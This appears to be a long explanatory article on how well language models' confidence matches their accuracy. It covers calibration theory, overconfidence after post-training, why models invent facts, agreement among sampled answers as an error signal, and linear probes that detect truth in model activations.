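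The condition is that the model can predict its own answers, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model has no idea when a minor poet died and would give a different year almost every time. If it can predict that its answers will scatter, it meets the condition just as well as a model that knows the date. Researchers can therefore check the condition without an answer key. The model got its information about correctness earlier, during training, when it saw text containing right answers and was penalised for excessive confidence on similar questions.

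In the example of the 100 questions, the model was calibrated overall but overconfident on geography and underconfident on chemistry. According to the theory, training should remove such errors if the model can also easily tell which subject a question belongs to. It can often do so from a few words, which requires much less than understanding the question.

### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1. They asked the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for the mathematics problems, after writing out their reasoning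 (a chain of thought).

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. The smallest Qwen model was an exception when it wrote full sentences on GSM8K. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. This fits the theory, which does not explicitly depend on a model's size or accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated if it gives varied answers to each question it tends to get wrong.

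Chain-of-thought reasoning often made the models poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems. This is consistent with the theory, since a model that needs to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the start. The base models became underconfident. For example, if 30 of the 50 samples on every question reach the correct answer and the rest give different wrong answers, the semantic confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is always right. A single answer drawn at random would be right 60% of the time, so in this example the model is underconfident only about the most common answer.

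The researchers also tested the condition directly on GSM8K, with Qwen base models of five sizes. They added a small component to each model and trained it to predict, immediately after the question, which answer the original model would give. For chain-of-thought answers, the component had to predict the result without writing out the reasoning. The models whose answers it predicted well were also better calibrated. This is good evidence for the theory, although it comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style on a single dataset.

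Some neural networks, including some image classifiers, are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how developers train them. Developers of image classifiers care about the share of images classified correctly, and they often keep training while the loss on new images gets worse, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

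### Who recognises the meanings?

For factual questions, a second language model, Qwen3-14B, reduces each answer to a short form and decides whether two answers mean the same thing, for instance whether "Seattle, WA" matches "Seattle". Because the tested model doesn't group its own answers, one could object that any semantic understanding in the experiment belongs to Qwen3-14B, and that the tested model only produces strings.

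The objection is correct that the experiment doesn't test whether the model can recognise a paraphrase, but the grouping can't be the source of the calibration. Qwen3-14B doesn't change the answers or how often they occur, and it doesn't see the correct answer when it extracts the short forms. If a model gave one answer, such as "Paris", in 45 of 50 samples on questions where it was right half the time, correct grouping would show that it was overconfident. When mathematics answers are given as a phrase or after a chain of thought, an ordinary program extracts the final answer and compares the strings. The base models were also calibrated on the phrase answers.

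The comparison of answer styles is more informative, because base models were about as well calibrated in sentences as in single words, even though the researchers varied the sentences in their worked examples to encourage different wordings. So the total probability the models give an answer roughly matches how often it is right, even when that probability is split among many strings. This is some evidence that they are sensitive to what an answer says, not only to how it is worded. The comparison did not cover reworded questions or negated statements, though. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) adds that good results on short answers do not show whether models are calibrated in long scientific answers, where each step depends on earlier ones.

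### What post-training changes

Post-training often rewards correct or preferred answers, and such rewards don't favour calibration. Suppose that, on some kind of question, a model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none. If the model picks its first choice 60% of the time and its second 40%, it earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average. If it always picks its first choice, it earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability it gives its first choice towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

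The size of the effect varies a lot between models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It tested the post-trained models both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that assistants normally use.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained, plain prompt | Calibration error, post-trained, chat |
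|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by about 13 percentage points on average with a plain prompt, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Every model's Brier score also got worse, so the gains in accuracy didn't make up for the overconfidence.

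The chat format matters partly because the models favour answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked whether it was correct. P(True), the probability the model gave to the answer being correct, was on average about 16 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Who gave an answer doesn't affect whether it is true, so at least part of this confidence comes from something other than evidence about the answer.

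Training on worked examples is also post-training, but it normally uses log loss, so the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts that it should harm calibration less. They compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The base version and one trained further on worked examples were both better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on examples reduced calibration error to 0.034 in a Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

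Overconfidence is often easy to correct afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely restored calibration in their post-trained models on three tests. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared post-trained models with their base versions layer by layer. When the two versions gave the same answer, their intermediate predictions were nearly the same, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. When the answers differed, the predictions diverged sharply at a middle layer. Luo and colleagues used the base model to choose a temperature for the post-trained one, without needing an answer key. This cut calibration error on MMLU from 16.7% to 2.4% for one Qwen model and from 10.8% to 2.9% for a Llama model.

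A single temperature works only if the post-trained scores still separate stronger answers from weaker ones. No adjustment to the scores can separate answers with identical scores, which are common in some commercial models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of exactly 100% on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%.

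### Why calibrated models still make things up

A base model can be calibrated and still state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that calibration makes some false statements unavoidable. They use a weak measure of calibration, δ, which covers only the statements to which the model gives a probability above a threshold. The threshold is one divided by the number of false statements. For one person's birthday, where 364 possible statements are false and one is true, it is 1/364. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total share of the training text.

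A model that knows no language can get a perfect δ while being wrong 364 times out of 365. If it spreads its probability evenly, each of the 365 statements gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold. The collection is then empty, so both totals and δ are zero.

Ordinary training tends to make δ small for the same reason that it rewards calibration over groups of answers. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the collected statements by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities so they sum to 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss initially changes at a rate of size δ. So if δ is not zero, moving the factor slightly in one direction would reduce the loss.

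Kalai and colleagues then consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and assume that the training text contains no errors. A model can't work out the birthday of someone who is missing from the text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how common such gaps are, which is to count the items that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday examples in the text concern people mentioned only once, then about 20% of future questions will concern people who weren't mentioned at all. For N training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

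share seen once − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples, 20% of which appear only once, and each birthday question has 364 possible wrong dates. If δ = 0, the model must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would no longer be calibrated to its training text, where people usually state a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that all language models must make false statements. Their bound applies to calibrated base models, and post-training could teach a model to abstain.

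Many tests discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

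Asking a model the same question several times can also reveal low confidence in an invented answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. Each reply looks like a fact on its own, but the variation is what one would expect from a model with low semantic confidence.

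### Where common text and truth differ

The myth from earlier, that humans use only ten percent of their brains, poses a different problem from rare birthdays, because there is plenty of text about it but much of that text is wrong. A model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at predicting popular mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, on subjects such as health, law and politics. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

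Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory doesn't predict calibration on TruthfulQA. The questions in that benchmark were chosen because the usual answer is wrong, so they aren't a fair sample of the text a model trained on. A model could match that text perfectly and still be confidently wrong on these questions.

Even so, Kadavath and colleagues found their large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed lettered options, and larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. This may be because the options make the prompt look like a quiz, and quizzes usually come with correct answers. If so, the same model can repeat a myth after one prompt and give it a suitably low probability after another, depending on what kind of text each prompt resembles.

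Post-training can reduce these errors. GPT-4's base version did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after post-training, the same process that made its calibration on MMLU worse. More recent results for small models are mixed. *TriEval* (2026) tested models on 30 of the TruthfulQA questions. Llama 3 8B got 12 right, Mistral 7B got 19 and the best model got 25. Claude Haiku scored zero because it wrote explanations where the test required a single letter. The scores are rough because there were so few questions, but questions about widely repeated cultural myths still misled the models most often.

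## What does agreement among repeated answers measure?

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the same person's birthday, it gave three different dates. Several methods score this kind of disagreement without an answer key, by collecting many answers from a model to the same question, grouping those that match, and measuring how concentrated the answers are in a few groups.

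Self-consistency voting samples several answers to a problem and chooses the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason through each problem 40 times. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the models had to find the distance between the stops. Google's PaLM model answered 40 miles when it always chose the most likely token, but random samples reached the right answer, 25, through two different lines of reasoning. Voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher on problems where more samples agreed, so the researchers suggested using agreement as a measure of confidence.

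Voting requires answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied the same idea to whole passages in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 articles in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. They checked every sentence of the original against the other versions, reasoning that a model repeats what it has learned about a person but invents something different each time if it has learned nothing.

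Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, measures agreement in meaning. The best-known test of it is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes these judgements.
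3. Find each group's share p of the total probability and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers in each group.

If seven of ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" say Paris, two say Rome and one says Berlin, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of 2.30, and ten that all say Paris an entropy of zero. But ten that all say Rome would also have an entropy of zero, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups. Entropy isn't a probability either, so someone has to convert it into one, using marked answers, before it can be calibrated.

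### How well it separates right answers from wrong ones

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models gave one-sentence answers to 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple mathematics. For each question, the researchers graded a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, and checked whether the entropy of the ten other answers predicted a mistake in it.

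| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the token sequences, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

The version that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities, so the method also works on commercial models where those aren't available. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in stronger models.

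Semantic entropy has also done well in newer comparisons. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.801 for the best of the trained classifiers and 0.646 for the probability of the answer's tokens. Semantic entropy takes much more computation than either, because it needs extra samples and a judge. Every method did far worse on a set of medical questions.

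*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested a Llama model with only a billion parameters. On one benchmark, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.769, just ahead of a related method, semantic density (0.760), and well ahead of the answer's token probability (0.618). Although semantic entropy discriminated better than token probability, it was worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.45 compared with 0.29. On another benchmark, semantic entropy's AUC was 0.540, close to random guessing.

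### Why agreement goes with correctness

Repeating a question doesn't bring in any new evidence about the answer. It only reveals how concentrated the model's probabilities already are.

Agreement among repeated answers measures how concentrated a model's answers are, which predicts correctness because a model tends to repeat facts it has learned and vary its answers when it guesses. If it picks a birthday at random, two samples match about once in 365 tries, whereas a date it has learned comes up nearly every time. In base models, the share of matching answers can even be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because ordinary training indirectly rewards it.

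Guesses scatter less when there are few possible answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates how much this matters on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Google's Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of them right. If it could reliably answer some questions and guessed evenly among the options on the rest, it could reliably answer 18% of the questions, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so a score can at best rank the reliable answers above all the errors and tie the lucky guesses with the errors. The highest possible AUC is then 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.735. Agreement among Gemma's answers had an AUC of 0.605.

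### Errors that repeat

A model repeats a mistake it has learned just as it repeats a fact. If it has picked up the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, it may state the myth in ten samples out of ten, with an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They say it is not meant for learned mistakes.

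Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's top answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from errors that weren't self-consistent with an AUC of 0.88, but its AUC for self-consistent errors was only 0.46. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, which selects errors with complete agreement. More surprisingly, signals that don't rely on repeated sampling also got worse. The AUC of P(True) fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and that of the answer's token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63.

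Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Self-consistent errors were about as common in the larger models as in the smaller ones, or slightly more common, but the larger models made far fewer of the other kind. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found many such errors on harder questions. Participants in a graduate computing course, 53 in all, drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often (62% of cases) and was wrong less often when it did (36%), although its overall accuracy was about the same. Chance in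 the sampling doesn't explain these errors, since everyone who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement on 28% of the questions, though a few of the official answers may be wrong.

Newer models showed a similar pattern in a small test of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7's repeated answers reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and it was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, was wrong on 20% of the questions where its answers reached 80% agreement.

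Repeated errors can also make voting harmful. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among three samples is right 35% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right only about 2% of the time. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that voting made a right answer less likely on 57% of the GPQA Diamond questions for a small Qwen model and on 66% for a small Llama model.

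Althoubi tests whether reasoning makes errors more repetitive by switching reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models. Comparing different models can't show this, because they also differ in size and training. He measures the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If five wrong answers are three 12s, a 15 and a 20, 3 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.3.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the larger model's figure was 0.49 with reasoning and 0.30 without. It was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five benchmarks. The result also held in the nine comparisons that had enough problems on which both modes made errors. Reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the model's samples were right from 37% to 14% on average, but it made the remaining errors harder to detect from disagreement.

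Token probabilities and agreement among answers can each detect some errors that the other misses. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines them for this reason, but errors that a model makes both consistently and confidently remain hard to find.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not have learned the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore passed each answer to a second model, trained a small classifier on that model's activations, and averaged the classifier's score with the score from a classifier trained on the first model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

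Some of the benefit may come from using a second model with more knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from a related 7-billion-parameter model, the best weighting gave the smaller model's activations zero weight. But even 3-billion-parameter models helped a little as checkers, so greater knowledge is probably not the whole explanation.

The remedy is weaker when models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. In a comparison of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

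These figures don't contradict the 9.6% overlap, because Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. For example, if Llama had missed 16% of the questions that Qwen got consistently wrong, and matched Qwen's answer on 60% of those, the overlap would also have been 9.6%. A second model is most useful on questions it can answer correctly, and agreement can be misleading when neither model can. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those 15, about twice the rate expected from the options each tended to choose.

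Forecasts of real events show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging three equally good forecasts with that correlation reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

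### Who decides that two answers match?

Calculating the entropy needs no understanding. Once ten answers have been sorted into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the clerk who recalibrated scores without reading the questions could work out that the entropy is 0.80. Sorting the answers is harder. If four of the seven Paris answers are "Paris" and three are "It's Paris", a program that compares exact strings puts them in two groups. The entropy then rises to 1.28, although the model's confidence in Paris is no lower.

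Farquhar and colleagues use GPT-3.5 to judge whether answers mean the same thing, and its judgements agreed well with people's. But it can still draw distinctions that don't matter. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998", GPT-3.5 put the answers in different groups, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

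The judge supplies part of what semantic understanding requires, since it treats paraphrased answers alike. But it only has to recognise that two answers have the same meaning, which doesn't require checking whether they are true. For example, a judge with no information about France could still group ten answers that wrongly give Rome as its capital.

Manakul and colleagues measured how much judging meaning helps to detect inaccurate sentences. Their crudest method gives a sentence a bad score if it contains a word that rarely appears in the other versions of the article. They compared it with a model trained to recognise contradictions and with ChatGPT, which they asked whether each version supported the sentence. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well each method finds the inaccurate sentences. Random guessing gets 73 because 73% of the sentences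 were inaccurate.

| How the method compares versions | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 |
| Contradiction model | 92.5 |
| ChatGPT | 93.4 |

Counting words achieved about three fifths of ChatGPT's improvement over guessing. Much of the signal was therefore available without judging meaning, though the judges clearly did better.

Answers in a standard form may not need a judge. Wang and colleagues compared the final numbers, and Althoubi's program matched numbers or option letters exactly. The entropy of the sampled answers still had an average AUC of 0.83 to 0.88 across Althoubi's eight models. Multiple-choice questions with lettered options don't even need sampling, because the model's next-token probabilities already give each letter's share of the answers.

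However, a model that repeats the same letter may be favouring a position in the list rather than a particular answer. It will then choose "C" whatever the content of option C. Ding tested this by shuffling the options of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%.

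## What do linear probes on a model's internal states detect?

A probe uses a model's activations to estimate the probability that a statement is true or an answer is right. Unlike token probabilities and agreement among answers, which come from the model's output, a probe may pick up information that has little effect on what the model writes.

### From activations to a probability

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, based on that token and the ones before it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually use the list for the last token of a statement, often the full stop, because only that list can reflect the whole statement.

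Call the list h. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

For example, if h is (2, 1), the weights are (1.5, −1) and b is −0.6, the total is 1.4 and the probability is 80%. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a statement gets a higher probability the further its activations lie in that direction. If the labels are "true" and "false", researchers call this a truth direction.

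To fit a probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model and choose the weights w and bias b that give the lowest log loss, usually with a penalty for large weights. The model itself doesn't change. With 4,096 weights, a probe can fit almost any set of labels on 1,000 statements, even labels assigned by tossing a coin, so only its results on new statements count.

This is Platt scaling with 4,096 inputs instead of one. The clerk who recalibrated scores without reading the questions could also fit a probe, since he would need only the numbers and the marks. Log loss makes the probe roughly calibrated on statements like those it was fitted to, but the constant b depends on what fraction of those statements were true. Suppose a probe is calibrated on a set in which half the statements are true, and someone uses it on otherwise similar statements of which only 20% are true. Only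 50% of the statements it scores at 80% will be true, although its AUC will be unchanged.

Probes also differ in what they predict. Some predict whether a statement the model reads is true, and others predict whether an answer the model writes is correct. The second kind can use the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It then gives every possible answer the same probability of being correct.

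### The word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early truth probe on 6,084 statements about six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their probe as a small neural network with three hidden layers, which is more complex than a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check whether it had learned something more general than the features of particular subjects.

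The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Accuracy was between 69% and 88% on the six subjects. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the results for the fourth-last layer:

| Subject | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations about the other subject |
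|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

A probe that ignored "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong on the 82% that it gets right without the "not". The real probes scored above 18% but still did worse than guessing. Even the probes in the last column did poorly, although their training included the plain version of every test statement.

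A probe can fail in this way if it detects how closely the words in a statement are associated. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives the example of "Beijing" and "China". The statement that Beijing is in China is true and its negation is false, but both contain the same closely associated words. Close association therefore correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones.

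Whether a linear probe trained on plain statements also works on negated ones depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes only on plain statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way also ranked the negated statements correctly.

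A linear probe can't separate true statements from false ones by combining association and negation itself. Let a be 1 if the city is in the country named and −1 if it isn't, and let n be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The statement is true if a and n are equal. A linear probe given only these two numbers computes w₁a + w₂n + b, which should be positive for both kinds of true statement and negative for both kinds of false one. But the results for the two kinds of true statement add up to 2b, as do those for the two kinds of false statement, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative. If a probe does separate true from false, the model must have combined association and negation before the probe was applied. This is evidence of semantic understanding in the narrow sense of giving a negation the opposite verdict, at least for simple sentences about cities.

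The choice of layer doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, because those probes used the last few layers of their model. Levinstein and Herrmann used an older model, a more complex probe and more varied statements, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

Levinstein and Herrmann have a broader objection, which applies even to probes that handle negation. People can only label statements as true or false when they are sure of the answer, so a probe trained on those labels might detect common belief or scientific acceptance instead of truth. In the same way, an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. Negated statements are easy to add to the training data, and adding popular myths would help to separate truth from common belief. But separating truth from what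 experts accept would require statements on which the experts are wrong, and nobody could label those reliably.

### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

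(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from saying 50% for everything.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers. Part of this advantage came from correcting a bias towards one of the two answers. Adjusting the threshold so that the models gave each answer equally often raised their accuracy to 67.2%. Ordinary probes trained with labels reached 83.7%.

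CCS also remained accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations apparently still contained information about the right answers even though the model's output had become less reliable.

However, the probabilities CCS produces aren't calibrated. A probe that gives 60% to "Yes" and 40% to "No" has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives them 99% and 1% has a loss of only 0.0001. As Levinstein and Herrmann note, training therefore pushes the probabilities towards 0% and 100% regardless of how uncertain the model is.

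CCS is also not guaranteed to find truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, if half the questions end with the word "banana" and half with "shed", a probe could give "Yes" 100% and "No" 0% after "banana", and the reverse after "shed". Both terms of the loss would be zero, although the probabilities would not depend on the right answers.

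The researchers tried this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" to each review at random, and CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. In many runs, it instead learned to identify the added word perfectly. Similarly, when the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

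Levinstein and Herrmann found the same weakness without adding anything to the text. They tested a CCS probe for the fourth-to-last layer of LLaMA 30B on plain and negated statements. It gave the plain statements an average probability of 99% of being true and the negated ones 1%, and its accuracy was 57%. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, even though CCS includes a step meant to remove the difference between plain and negated statements.

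### Changing the activations

Marks and Tegmark used labels but tried to rule out other explanations for their probes' success, such as that the probes might detect whether text is probable instead of whether it is true. For statements that place a city in a country, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. For negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore used text that stated no facts to train other probes to distinguish probable from improbable text. On some sets of statements where probable text tends to be false, these probes did worse than chance at detecting truth.

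The truth probes did much better. In the larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

The researchers then tested whether the models used these directions. They showed a model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for it to label. If the third statement was false, they added the truth direction to the model's activations at the end of the statement, and if it was true, they subtracted it. An effect of 0 means the change made no difference to the label. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

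| Source of the direction | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and negations, ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

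The difference of averages is the model's average activation on the true statements minus its average activation on the false ones. Ordinary probes classified the statements about as accurately, but in the smaller model the directions they found had much less effect. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses the direction the probe found.

In the third row, the direction for probable text also had a large effect, which is a problem for the claim that these directions represent truth. This may be because all these tests used plain statements about Spanish words, whose truth and log-probability had a correlation of 0.95. The same test on negated statements would better separate truth from probability.

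Training on text could produce a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a one-layer model whose training sequences each contain two facts. In some sequences both answers are correct, and in the others both are random. If the first answer is wrong, the second is random, but if the first is right, the second almost certainly is too. Log loss therefore rewards the model for adjusting its confidence in the second answer according to whether the first is correct, and a truth direction emerges as the model learns to do this. If errors in real text also tend to occur together, learning to predict text with calibrated probabilities could make larger models sensitive to truth.

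### Predicting whether the model's own answer is right

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They found that the most informative activations are those for the words that make the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives AUCs for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on trivia, mathematics and Winobias, which tests for gender stereotypes.

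| Score | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True), at the answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

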